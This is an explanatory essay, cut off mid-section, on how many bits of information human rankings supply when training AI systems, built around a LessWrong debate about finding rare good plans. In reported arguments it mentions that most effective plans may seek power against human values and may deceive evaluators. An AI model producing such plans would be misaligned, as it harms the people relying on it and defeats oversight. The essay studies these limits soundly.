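# Ranking AI Outputs: How Much Information Human Evaluators Can Supply

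## The question: can rankings find one good plan in ten billion?

Developers often train AI systems on human rankings. A person reads several outputs a system produced for the same request and ranks them from best to worst. Training then makes the system more likely to produce outputs like the ones near the top. These methods are usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they are a large part of how a language model that only continues text becomes an assistant that answers questions.

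A ranking is ordinal feedback, which means it gives the order of the outputs but not how good each one is or how far apart they are. Developers accept this limited feedback because it is easy to collect and fairly reliable. Most people can tell which of two summaries is better even when they couldn't score either one consistently. But nobody can collect millions of rankings of long research plans or engineering designs that each take an expert a full day to judge, so the amount of information in each ranking becomes important. Information theory measures that amount in bits, which makes it possible to compare what evaluators can supply with what a system needs.

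### From a ranking to a trained system

Training starts from a pretrained model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing. The model draws each word from a probability distribution, so repeating a request produces different candidate responses. An evaluator then ranks them. Ranking two candidates is called a pairwise comparison, and ranking a larger number K is called a K-wise ranking.

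Training may run through millions of outputs, far more than any evaluator can read. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to stand in for the evaluator. It takes a request and an output and returns one number, a score. The scores begin as noise, and training adjusts them until they reproduce the evaluator's choices. The standard formula for this, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into the probability that the evaluator prefers output A to output B:

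$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option that leads by two points has an 88% chance. Training sets the scores to make the evaluator's actual choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scale has no natural zero, and a bad option can score high if the others are worse.

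In the last stage, the system writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the system's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually penalize the system for drifting far from the pretrained model, because the reward model learned from outputs like the pretrained model's and its scores become unreliable on very different ones. They can also repeat the process by sampling from the improved system, collecting new rankings, and retraining the reward model.

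Human judgment enters only when people rank outputs. A few thousand rankings can steer millions of outputs as long as the reward model generalises correctly from the outputs people read to the rest. The case for rankings depends on this generalisation, and most doubts about rankings concern it too.

### What the bits measure

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. An answer that had probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so rarer answers carry more. Learning that a one-in-eight event has happened, for example, provides three bits. People discussing human feedback use "bit" for several quantities that are easy to confuse.

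The number of *label bits* in an evaluator's answer is the most information it could carry, $\log_2$ of the number of possible answers. A pairwise comparison has two possible answers, so it has one label bit. An ordering of four outputs has 24 possible answers, so it has about 4.6 label bits.

*Useful bits* are the part of the label bits that gives the learner information about what the evaluator wants (technically, mutual information). If the learner is already 99% sure which of two outputs the evaluator will prefer, the comparison still has one label bit, but it yields at most 0.08 useful bits on average.

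*Selection bits* measure how far a search has narrowed the set of possible outputs. Picking the best of $2^n$ outputs takes $n$ selection bits, so picking the best of 1,024 takes ten.

These quantities don't convert into one another at a fixed rate. A program that tries a billion passwords against a lock achieves 30 selection bits without asking a human anything. An evaluator can answer a thousand questions without advancing the search if the answers were all predictable or the learner draws the wrong conclusions from them.

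### The exchange on LessWrong

The question about rare plans comes from the comments under Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a post on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers. The post, online by June 2022, is a lightly fictionalised conversation between Raemon and the alignment researcher John Wentworth. In it, someone asks an imagined oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth thinks the space of possible plans is exponentially large and most plans fail. He argues that most of the ones that would work involve gathering resources and power in ways that are hostile to human values, because specifying a power-seeking plan takes few bits and specifying what humans care about takes a great many. He thinks many people badly misjudge this, picturing a hundred plans, perhaps half of them reasonable.

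Raemon finds two problems with the obvious defence of reading each plan and discarding the bad ones. The reader may fail to recognise a bad plan, and even a reader who never errs has to read many plans before reaching a good one.

The second problem is the rarity of good plans. In *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies*, the user jsteinhardt did not see why it should matter so much whether good plans make up 1% of the total or 0.00000001%. Given any method for telling good plans from bad, one can use an optimizer to search for the good ones. The difficulty is then generating enough bits, 7 in the first case and 33 in the second, which jsteinhardt did not regard as a qualitative difference. The user also thought it would be surprising to reach 50 bits and only then run into a fundamental obstacle.

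The number of bits grows with the logarithm of rarity, so each thousandfold increase in rarity adds only about ten bits. If effort grew in proportion to the number of bits, finding a one-in-ten-billion plan would take about five times as much effort as finding a one-in-a-hundred plan, even though it is a hundred million times rarer.

Another user, habryka, asked what one would attach the optimizer to in practice if evaluating a plan means thinking about its consequences for ten hours. In reply, jsteinhardt pointed to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2017 paper that used the pipeline above, training a network to imitate the evaluator's judgments and then running reinforcement learning against the network. jsteinhardt thought current versions of that technique could easily supply 33 bits.

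This did not persuade habryka, who first objected that finding even one plan that deserves approval would require sampling $10^8$ plans on average. At ten hours each, that would take roughly 100,000 years. It was therefore unclear to habryka what a reward model could learn from such a sparse signal.

The answer was that the count assumes evaluators only call plans "good" or "bad" and have no way to tell the bad ones apart. In practice, the evaluator ranks the plans, and the system moves towards the better ones. One experiment in the 2017 paper taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. jsteinhardt conceded that the robot would have had a hard time learning anything if the evaluators had answered only "is this a successful backflip?" Instead, they chose which of two attempts looked more like a backflip, which is informative even when both attempts are hopeless.

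Habryka thought this changed the problem "quite a bit" and helped, though it was not obvious how much. Habryka guessed that even with a rank-ordering, nobody would get the 33 bits out in any reasonable amount of time when each evaluation takes ten hours. That is the claim to test rankings against. More "mechanistic and detailed feedback" made habryka more hopeful, but habryka doubted that anyone would work out how to give it in situations like this one.

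### Checking the numbers

The two sides were using different rates. A rate of 0.00000001% is $10^{-10}$, or one plan in ten billion. Since $\log_2(10^{10})$ is 33.2, jsteinhardt's figure of 33 bits is right, as is the figure of 7 bits for the 1% case, rounded from 6.6. The sceptic read the same digits without the percent sign and got one plan in $10^8$, which would be 26.6 bits.

| Rate of good plans | Selection bits | Expected reading to meet one, at ten hours a plan |
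|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.6 | 1,000 hours |
| 1 in $10^8$ | 26.6 | 114,000 years |
| 1 in $10^{10}$ | 33.2 | 11 million years |

The correction makes the sceptic's figure a hundred times worse but doesn't change the argument, because 114,000 years is also too long for anyone to spend reading. The years are calculated for reading round the clock.

Measuring the objection in useful bits shows why the reply about comparisons has force. When one plan in ten billion is good, an evaluator who approves or rejects plans drawn at random will reject almost every one, and the learner can predict this. Each verdict has one label bit but yields, on average, only about 3.5 billionths of a useful bit. A comparison between two bad plans can yield up to one useful bit, or about 300 million times as much, because the learner may be unable to predict which plan the evaluator will prefer. The sampling argument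 alone therefore rules out approval and rejection, but not ranking.

The claim that ranking will not supply the 33 bits either is false for label bits. Fourteen plans have about 87 billion possible orderings, so a complete ranking of them carries 36 label bits, and an evaluator who takes ten hours per plan could finish the reading in 140 hours, about a month of working time. The claim looks much stronger for selection bits. Choosing the best of fourteen random plans is a one-in-fourteen selection, which supplies 3.8 selection bits. The chance that any of the fourteen is good is about one in 700 million, so the evaluator would almost certainly be ranking only bad plans.

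To get from that list to a good plan, the reward model has to extrapolate. It must learn, from the differences among bad plans, a measure of quality that still holds for plans far better than any on the list. This is plausible for backflips, because a robot that gets its legs off the ground is closer to a backflip than one that lies still, and the next attempt can start from there. It is far less clear whether plans for curing cancer can be improved step by step in this way, since a plan can improve in every respect the evaluator notices and still have a fatal flaw that the evaluator missed.

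### When the evaluator is sometimes wrong

The user JBlack pursued this last point. Any test for harmfulness will sometimes pass a harmful plan, say one time in a million. If there are a hundred bad plans for each good one, that test is excellent, because good plans outnumber bad ones by 10,000 to one among those that pass. If there are $10^{50}$ bad plans for each good one, a figure that had come up in the thread, then $10^{44}$ bad plans pass for each good one. If one plan in ten billion is good, about 10,000 bad plans pass for each good one. A test with an error rate of one in a million supplies about 20 bits of information, and picking out one plan in ten billion takes about 33.

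In reply, jsteinhardt noted that this would put a fixed ceiling on the bits anyone could produce. An error rate of 1 in 128 would allow at most 7 bits, whereas in practice people double-check and combine several sources of information. Combining tests does help if they are independent. Two independent tests that are each wrong once in a million are both wrong once in a trillion, which would cut the number of bad plans per good one from 10,000 to 0.01. JBlack answered that the tests are not independent. A plan that deceives a careful reader on Monday will probably deceive the same reader on Tuesday, and may deceive a colleague with the same training. JBlack suspected that in complex domains the number of checks and types of check needed grows faster than linearly, but offered this as an intuition, and nobody in the exchange had data on it.

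JBlack thought that highly effective plans are more likely to be harmful, because people have already optimised hard for the things they care about, and the remaining large gains tend to require sacrificing something the instructions left out. If so, a ranking that mostly tracks how well a plan would work could lead the search towards harmful plans, and more rankings would get it there faster.

### Recognising and finding

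A separate objection from habryka would hold even if the evaluator were perfect and free. Counting bits treats the system as if it proposed plans at random and needed only a filter, but a system may propose bad plans for structural reasons. A go program that loses 99.999% of its games against an expert still wins one in 100,000, but that doesn't mean someone could distil from it a program that wins half. (habryka describes the gap between those win rates as "only 33 bits" too, but it is nearer 16.) The occasional win was luck, and the program contains no reliable source of good moves for training to amplify.

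In the go example, programs did get from random play to superhuman strength through reinforcement learning, so the distance is not a barrier in itself. But they played millions of games, and a finished game of go can be scored automatically and instantly. If scoring each game took ten hours, the example would support habryka's argument.

The broader disagreement was over whether being able to recognise good answers means being able to find them. To habryka, the claim that it does sounded like assuming away much of the P versus NP problem, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Reversing a hash function is the standard example, since an answer is quick to check but nobody knows a practical way to find one. The reply was that the sampling objection had been statistical, that the evaluator's answers contain too little signal, while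 P versus NP is about computation. Another part of the reply was that worst-case results of that kind have been poor guides to machine learning, since training a neural network is intractable in the worst case but works well in practice.

When pressed on how general the claim was, jsteinhardt narrowed it, saying that for the large majority of problems that come up in machine learning, if you can distinguish good answers, you can find them with some engineering work. In response, habryka asked whether searching for safe plans is that sort of problem, since it is easy to tell whether a self-driving car has crashed but much harder to build one that doesn't. Still, habryka thought jsteinhardt had a good point, and reported being confused about which problems the narrower claim applies to.

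### How many bits, then?

In the thread under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, jsteinhardt agreed that 33 bits was "way too optimistic" and gave a new 50% interval of 1,000 to 100,000 bits, meaning that the true figure was as likely to fall inside the range as outside it. The comment gives no derivation and does not specify which kind of bit the range refers to. If these are selection bits, even 1,000 would describe a search for one plan in $2^{1000}$, a number with 302 digits. If they are bits of feedback that people must supply during training, the range estimates how much feedback is needed to get the original 33 selection bits, or between about 30 and 3,000 bits of feedback for each bit of selection. The second reading fits the talk of generating bits much better.

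Under that interpretation, we can roughly estimate the time needed. Comparing two plans that nobody has read before takes twenty hours and yields at most one bit. A thousand bits would then take 20,000 hours, or about ten people working for a year. A hundred thousand bits would take two million hours, or about a thousand people working for a year. Longer rankings would lower these figures, because evaluators could read a plan once and compare it with many others. Errors and predictable answers would raise them.

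The two positions were closer than they sounded. jsteinhardt thought it unlikely that one could generate 100 bits and then meet a *fundamental* obstacle, "as opposed to an engineering / cost obstacle". The sceptic's claim was about cost, given ten hours per evaluation and a reasonable amount of time. A thousand person-years of expert reading is possible in principle, but it might be more than anyone will pay for. Much also depends on how rare good plans are, and the figures of 1% and 0.00000001% were illustrations, not measurements. Wentworth had been counting across all possible plans, but a pretrained model does not draw from all of them. It has already learned a great deal about which plans people write down and approve of, so the base rate among its outputs, the share that is good before any feedback, could be far higher. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose debates with Eliezer Yudkowsky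 had prompted the post, raised a related doubt in the comments. If "cure cancer" is replaced with "win a chess game against a grandmaster", the argument has the same structure but a false conclusion, so the structure alone cannot show how hard any particular task is.

Two of jsteinhardt's remarks went beyond ranking. An evaluator who rejects every plan could still mark which part of each plan was at fault, and a sufficiently capable system could predict what its evaluators would approve of by modelling them well, without having seen an approved example. The first is close to the detailed feedback that made habryka more hopeful. A pairwise comparison records only one bit of what an evaluator learns. Someone who has thought for ten hours about a plan's consequences usually knows which step fails, what would have to be true for the plan to succeed, and whether the flaw is an oversight or runs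 through the whole design.

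## How much information one ranking carries

An evaluator who has spent ten hours on each of several plans can do more than name the better of two. With K outputs to rank, the evaluator can put any of the K first, any of the remaining K − 1 second, and so on until one is left. That makes K × (K − 1) × … × 1 possible rankings, a number mathematicians write as K!. The ceiling on label bits is the logarithm of that number:

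$$\log_2(K!) = \log_2 K + \log_2(K-1) + \dots + \log_2 2$$

Each term is the most information that one of the evaluator's choices could carry. The first term, $\log_2 K$, comes from choosing the best output, and it equals the selection bits gained by keeping only that output. The other terms come from ranking the remaining outputs.

| Outputs ranked | Reading time | Label bits | Label bits per hour | Selection bits from keeping the best |
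|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 hours | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 4 | 40 hours | 4.6 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 9 | 90 hours | 18.5 | 0.21 | 3.2 |
| 14 | 140 hours | 36.3 | 0.26 | 3.8 |

Longer rankings yield more label bits per hour because the evaluator can compare each new plan with all those already read. But the rate improves slowly. Ranking a thousand plans would take one person five working years and still yield less than one label bit per hour. The table also leaves out the time spent sorting. Identifying one of 87 billion possible orderings takes at least 37 yes-or-no comparisons, which at fifteen minutes each adds at least nine hours to the 140. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes rankings in general as more informative than pairs but a heavier burden on evaluators, though most of that burden is reading when each output takes ten hours to read.

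Ranking fourteen plans gives more label bits than the 33 from the LessWrong exchange, but those bits identify the order of plans the evaluator has already read, not one plan among billions. The best of fourteen random plans beats, on average, about 93% of all plans, and 32.5 of the label bits describe only the order of the other thirteen.

### When the evaluator makes mistakes

The ceiling also assumes an evaluator who never errs. Suppose instead that the evaluator picks the worse of two outputs with probability $e$. The most useful bits that one such answer can supply, which information theorists call its capacity, is

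$$1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

$H(e)$ is the uncertainty that remains about the right answer after the evaluator has given one. It is zero for a perfect evaluator and one bit for an evaluator who tosses a coin. An evaluator who is right 73% of the time has $H(0.27) = 0.84$, so each answer supplies 0.16 bits of information. This is much less than 73% suggests, because the learner already had a 50% chance of guessing correctly and the answer only raises that to 73%.

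In the Bradley–Terry model, 73% is the accuracy that goes with a lead of one point. Larger leads make the evaluator more reliable:

| Lead in score | Chance of picking the better output | Most useful bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.47 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.72 |

Comparing two plans of nearly equal quality therefore wastes most of the evaluator's reading. Comparing an excellent plan with a hopeless one can waste it too, because the learner could probably have predicted the answer. A comparison is useful when the evaluator can easily judge which plan is better but the learner would have trouble predicting that judgment.

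Nobody can look up which of two plans is truly better, so researchers usually measure how often two evaluators agree. An agreement rate is not an accuracy rate. Take 73% again, as an illustration. If the first evaluator's judgment is by definition what the system should learn, the second evaluator is right 73% of the time and supplies 0.16 bits. If both are trying to apply the same standard, with equal reliability and independent errors, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Each one's accuracy $p$ then satisfies

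$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$$

which gives $p \approx 0.84$ and about 0.36 useful bits per comparison. The same agreement rate thus supports two estimates that differ by more than a factor of two. Errors that the evaluators share would push the agreement rate up without making either of them more accurate.

Collecting 33.2 useful bits from pairwise comparisons would take at least 34 comparisons from a perfect evaluator, 92 from one who is right 84% of the time, and 210 from one who is right 73% of the time. If the evaluator has to read two new plans for every comparison, this would take 680, 1,840 and 4,200 hours. A person works roughly 2,000 hours a year. These figures are minimums because they are reached only if the learner assigns equal probability to both answers before every comparison.

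### What people's ratings carry

An evaluator could also score each output instead of comparing them. In *How Many Bits Per Rating*, Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012) worked out how to measure the information in such scores. They studied recommender systems, which suggest films or products based on a user's past ratings. They defined a preference as a tendency to behave consistently as if one valued something, and sought to measure the mutual information between a user's preference and rating.

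Nobody can observe a user's preference directly, so the researchers used pairs of ratings that the same user gave the same item on two occasions. If only the preference links the two ratings, the information they share cannot exceed the information either one carries about the preference, so the shared information is a lower bound on what one rating carries. This assumes that the errors in the two ratings are independent and that the user's taste did not change in between. Users who remember their first rating and repeat it will inflate the figure, and users who have changed their minds will lower it.

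Kluver and colleagues applied this to data from an earlier study and found 0.423 bits per rating on a two-point scale, 0.825 on a six-point scale and 0.813 on a ten-point scale. The label bits for those scales are 1, 2.6 and 3.3. The measured information nearly doubled from two points to six but didn't increase from six to ten, presumably because users couldn't apply the extra grades consistently.

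The two-point result suggests how far the lower bound may be below the true value. If users gave the two answers equally often, 0.423 shared bits would mean that the first and second ratings matched about 86% of the time. Each rating would then be right about 93% of the time, by the reasoning above for two evaluators, and would carry about 0.62 bits. Real users probably don't split their ratings evenly, so this is only a rough guide.

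Because finer scales take longer to use, Kluver and colleagues also multiplied bits per rating by ratings per second. They estimated 0.108 bits per second for the two-point scale and 0.188 for the ten-point scale, which works out at about 3.9 and 4.3 seconds per rating. The ten-point scale therefore supplied more information per second despite being slower. They based these estimates on separate earlier studies. At the time, nobody had tested this directly by assigning users to different scales and asking them to rate everything twice.

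Those few seconds don't include the time it takes to watch a film. If a plan takes ten hours to read, giving a ten-minute answer instead of a four-second one adds less than 2% to the evaluator's total time. For outputs this long, the feedback format that extracts the most information per output will also be close to the best per hour, which is a strong reason to ask for more than thumbs up or thumbs down.

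Older research in psychology also gives reason to expect finer scales to stop helping. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments on absolute judgment, in which people identify a stimulus without another to compare it with. In one experiment, listeners heard a tone and had to say which of a known set it was. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but mistakes were frequent with five or more, and they made many with fourteen. The information in their answers levelled off at about 2.5 bits per judgment, equivalent to telling about six tones apart perfectly. Miller called this limit the observer's channel capacity. Identifying one of fourteen equally likely tones without error would take 3.8 bits.

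Someone could report more than 2.5 bits about a research plan, because the tones differed only in pitch, and people can convey more about things that vary in several respects, though with less precision on each. The limit also doesn't apply directly to ranking, because a person who can't place fourteen plans on a scale may still be able to compare them two at a time. Long reading times weaken the advantage of comparing in pairs. An evaluator who finishes the fourteenth plan in week four has to compare it with a memory of the plan from week one, or with notes on it, which is closer to absolute judgment than to comparing two tones played one after the other.

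### A model of noisy rankings

To say how much a noisy ranking is worth, one needs a model of how evaluators err when they rank. The standard choice is the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to longer lists. If $r_1$ is the score of the output that the evaluator put first, $r_2$ the score of the one put second, and so on, then the model gives that ranking the probability

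$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r_k}}{e^{r_k} + e^{r_{k+1}} + \dots + e^{r_K}}$$

The factors in the product, from left to right, correspond to an evaluator picking the best output from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on until none are left. At each step, an output's chance of being picked is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. With two outputs, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

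For example, an evaluator ranking three plans with true scores of 2, 1 and 0 puts the best plan first 67% of the time. When they do, they put the middle plan second 73% of the time, so the whole ranking is correct just under half the time. A ranking of three plans has 2.6 label bits. If the learner knows the three scores but has no information about which plan has which score, this evaluator's ranking supplies 0.62 useful bits, about a quarter of the maximum.

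Some versions of the model include a setting for how noisy the evaluator is. In *Online Learning and Equilibrium Computation with Ranking Feedback* (2026), this setting is a temperature that divides the scores. As the temperature approaches zero, the evaluator always puts the higher-scoring output first, and the ranking then gives no information about the size of the gaps between scores.

Under an equivalent description of the model, the evaluator forms one impression of each output, equal to its true score plus a random error, and then sorts the impressions. The errors are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side. A ranking of fourteen plans therefore contains fourteen random errors, however many pairs one extracts from it.

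### Ranking compared with choosing the best

Developers could ask evaluators to name only the best output in a set, which is easier than ranking all of them. In *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, Saha and Gopalan (2018) proved how the two compare when evaluators follow the Plackett–Luce model. In each round, their learner shows the evaluator a subset of k of the n items and gets an answer. It must eventually produce a ranking of all n items that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, misorders only items whose Plackett–Luce weights lie within $\epsilon$ of each other. These weights are the exponentials of the scores, scaled so that the largest is 1.

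If the evaluator names only the winner, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to

$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{n}{\delta}$$

The subset size k does not appear in this formula, so asking for the best of fourteen items is, up to a constant factor, no better than asking for the best of two. Saha and Gopalan proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. This seems odd because a choice among fourteen items has 3.8 label bits, compared with only one for a choice between two.

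One of their algorithms shows why larger groups give no advantage. It picks a reference item, divides the others into groups that each include the reference, and estimates how often every item beats the reference. The number of groups falls in proportion to 1/k, where k is the group size. But a round helps to compare an item with the reference only if one of those two wins, and in a group of k similar items each wins about one round in k. The algorithm therefore needs about k times as many rounds per group, which cancels the reduction in groups.

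If the evaluator instead ranks the top m items in the subset, the number of rounds falls by a factor of m. No algorithm that treats all items alike can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Ranking fourteen items completely in each round would take about a fourteenth as many rounds as comparing pairs.

Rounds with more plans take longer to read, though. Suppose that every round uses plans the evaluator has not read before, at 10 hours per plan, and that pairwise comparisons would take N rounds, or 20N hours. Complete rankings of k plans take about N/k rounds of 10k hours each, which is 10N hours regardless of k. Naming only the winner takes N rounds of 10k hours, seven times as long as pairwise comparisons when k is fourteen. These ratios are not exact, because the theorem leaves constant factors open. They still suggest that complete rankings reduce the reading time by roughly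 half, rather than by the factor of five implied by the count of label bits. This is probably because the evaluator's impression of each output has its own random error. A ranking of k outputs contains k noisy impressions, so the number of impressions grows only in proportion to the reading time.

The proof requires the evaluator's errors to be independent each time the algorithm repeats a group. A person who ranks the same fourteen plans again next week will probably reproduce last week's ranking, mistakes included. Reusing plans would therefore be far less work for the evaluator, but it would probably violate the proof's requirement.

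Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that having an evaluator rank K outputs at a time reduces the number of questions by a factor proportional to K when K is small. Their method relies on the Plackett–Luce model, in which comparisons within one ranking are independent if the pairs have no output in common. Under this model, a learner could submit seven copies of plan A and seven of plan B for a single ranking and receive seven independent verdicts on which plan is better. Wang and colleagues warned that this benefit may be an artifact of the model, because a real evaluator is unlikely to judge identical copies independently.

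### Using the whole ranking

The common practice is to split a ranking into pairs and train the reward model on each pair as if the evaluator had judged it separately. A ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairs but has only 18.5 label bits, because many of the pairs follow from others. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how treating those pairs as separate evidence caused a problem when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early language model that followed instructions. Evaluators ranked between four and nine outputs for each request, and the resulting pairs were highly correlated. When the developers shuffled the pairs into the dataset, the reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned details of those particular outputs that didn't carry over to new ones. The developers fixed this by processing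 all the pairs from one request together and averaging them, so that a ranking of nine outputs, which produces 36 pairs, did not count six times as much as a ranking of four, which produces 6.

The alternative is to fit the Plackett–Luce formula to the complete ranking. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compared the two approaches mathematically. They assumed that the true score is a weighted sum of d known features of an output, so that learning what the evaluator wants means learning d weights. Both approaches converge on the right weights. With n rankings, the error in both is at most proportional to

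$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, so halving the error takes about four times as many rankings. Zhu and colleagues also showed that fitting complete rankings gives estimates that vary less from one sample to another once n is large. Splitting a ranking into pairs therefore discards some information, though not enough to stop the reward model from learning.

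*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) more directly tested the gain from ranking, using robot experiments. A learning algorithm had to estimate the weights in a hidden scoring rule for two simulated tasks, driving a car on a highway and landing a spacecraft. It generated 25 questions, each showing three or five possible movements. The answers named only the best movement in one condition and ranked all of them in the other. Ranking gave clearly better estimates with both three and five options, and ranking three options worked as well as choosing the best of five.

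Label bits predict that last result quite well. A ranking of three has 2.6 label bits and a choice among five has 2.3. If each option took ten hours to judge, the ranking would also take less time, 30 hours per question instead of 50. But the answers in these experiments came from a simulation whose hidden scoring rule had exactly the form the learner assumed, so the experiments show what ranking gains when the model of the evaluator is correct.

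The gain is harder to find when the rankings come from a judge that doesn't follow the formula. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, August 2026) replaced the human evaluator with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model that can read images. A simulated robot arm tried to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. In each of 182 training rounds, the researchers drew four groups of images at random from the arm's past attempts, and Luna ranked the images in each group by how close the task was to completion. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train the arm.

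In each pair of success rates in the table below, the first is for Plackett–Luce and the second is for splitting the same kind of ranking into pairs. The label bits are for the 728 questions in a full training run.

| Images per question | Label bits | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 728 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| 3 | 1,900 | 74% / 83% | 40% / 44% | 22% / 36% |
| 4 | 3,300 | 86% / 84% | 48% / 52% | 41% / 45% |
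| 5 | 5,000 | 81% / 89% | 54% / 47% | 26% / 7% |

Rankings of five images had almost seven times as many label bits as single comparisons, but success rates did not consistently improve. Katkuri and colleagues present Plackett–Luce as competitive because at least one ranking length did well on each task, but picking the best of three lengths after seeing the results favours the method. In direct tests against splitting, only one difference looked significant (26% against 7% on the button task), and it was no longer significant once they corrected for running several tests. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, because each figure averages only five training runs and the standard errors reach 22 percentage points.

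Katkuri and colleagues also describe theoretical work by Lee, Yi and Oh, who showed that longer rankings can reduce the number of samples a learner needs if the learner chooses informative outputs to rank. The robot study drew its images at random, so many groups probably contained images that looked almost alike. As the Bradley–Terry table above shows, ranking nearly equal outputs supplies hardly any useful bits.

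Asking fewer questions did seem to reduce success on the drawer task. When the researchers cut the number of three-image groups per round from four to one, average success fell from 74% to 49% with Plackett–Luce and from 83% to 55% with splitting. Each method failed completely in at least one of the five runs.

The study included an "oracle" baseline, which presumably used the simulator's own measure of success instead of Luna's judgments. With it, the robot closed the door in every test, while no method that relied on Luna averaged more than 54%. The accuracy of the judgments, or how much a single image can show about progress, probably limited the robot on that task more than the length of the rankings did.

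## How rankings guide a search towards rare outputs

A ranking helps find a rare output only if it changes where the learner looks next. N bits of feedback can redirect a search only so far, but the minimum needed to find one plan in ten billion is surprisingly small. How much more feedback a search needs in practice depends on whether bad outputs give any clue to where the good ones are.

### The counting bound

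Suppose an evaluator answers N yes-or-no questions and the learner then commits to one output. There are only $2^N$ possible series of answers, so the feedback can lead the learner to at most $2^N$ different outputs. Its chance of committing to a good one is at most

$$P(\text{success}) \le 2^N \times p$$

where p is the base rate, taken here as the best chance that any learner has without feedback.

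This follows from comparing the learner with a second one that runs the same program but gets no feedback and tosses a coin for each answer. With probability $1/2^N$, the coin tosses all match the evaluator's answers, and the second learner then commits to the same output as the first. So it succeeds at least $1/2^N$ times as often. But coin tosses contain no information about what the evaluator wants, so the second learner's chance of success is at most p. The first learner's chance is therefore at most $2^N$ times p. The argument still works if the learner chooses each question after hearing the earlier answers.

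*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proves the same inequality but uses it to limit the chance that analysts mislead themselves when they choose each analysis after seeing the results of the last one. The one-line proof adds up the chance of a misleading result over every record the analyst might have seen.

With a base rate of one in ten billion, ten bits of feedback can raise the chance of success to at most one in ten million. Twenty bits can raise it to about one in 9,500, thirty to 11%, and 33 to 86%. Certainty requires 33.2 bits, which means 34 yes-or-no answers.

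N must count label bits, because the average number of useful bits can greatly understate what feedback makes possible. Suppose an evaluator reveals the whole answer one time in ten and otherwise says nothing. This supplies 3.3 useful bits on average. With N set to 3.3, the formula would give a one-in-a-billion chance of success, but the learner succeeds one time in ten.

Thirty-four answers are necessary, but they are enough only if each one rules out half of the remaining possibilities. The learner has to find questions whose answers do this, and the evaluator has to be able to answer them.

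### A secret ten-digit code

If the plans were ten-digit codes and exactly one code was right, the base rate would still be one in ten billion. The learner would submit codes, and the evaluator would need ten hours to judge each one.

If the evaluator says only "right" or "wrong", each wrong attempt rules out only one code. The learner's best strategy is then to try codes in random order without repeats, which takes about $5 \times 10^9$ attempts on average. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) includes a proof of this in its survey of searches that learn about a problem only by testing candidate answers. At ten hours per attempt, the search takes 5.7 million years. That is half the 11 million years calculated earlier for plans drawn at random, because this learner never tries the same code twice.

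Now suppose the evaluator compares two codes and says which has more correct digits, or that they tie. The learner starts with 0000000000 and 1000000000. These differ only in the first digit, so if either code wins, its first digit is right. If they tie, the first digit is neither 0 nor 1, and the learner moves on to 2 against 3, then 4 against 5, and so on. The first digit takes at most five comparisons, and the whole code takes at most fifty. The evaluator reads two codes per comparison, so fifty comparisons take 1,000 hours. The average is 30 comparisons, or 600 hours.

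An evaluator who marks which digits are correct shortens the search further. The learner submits all zeros, then all ones, and so on up to all eights. Any position still unmarked after these nine attempts must contain a 9, so the learner has the code after at most 90 hours of reading.

| What the evaluator says | Attempts | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 5 billion on average | 5.7 million years |
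| Which of two codes has more correct digits, or a tie | at most 100 | at most 1,000 hours |
| Which digits are correct | at most 9 | at most 90 hours |

The secret, the reading time per code and the evaluator's accuracy are the same in every row. People may find it much harder to mark errors in a real plan than in a code, but the table shows how much an evaluator's knowledge can help a learner who receives it.

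None of these searches reaches the counting bound. Fifty comparisons with three possible answers have 79 label bits, more than twice the 33.2 that the bound requires. Much of the surplus is lost because the answers are predictable. When the learner first compares two values for a digit, the chance of a tie is 80%.

In Doerr's general version of the bound, finding one item among |S| takes at least about $\log_k|S|$ tests if each test has k possible results. Doerr warns that the true number is often higher, because some results are much more likely than others and because fewer results remain possible late in a search. For example, marking ten digits has 1,024 possible results, or ten label bits, which would suggest three or four attempts. But each digit in the first code has a 90% chance of being wrong, so the first marks yield only 4.7 useful bits on average.

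### What a search loses by seeing only the order

The evaluator could also report the number of correct digits. In *Ranking-Based Black-Box Complexity*, Doerr and Winzen (2011) asked how much harder a search becomes when it uses only the order of its guesses, not their scores.

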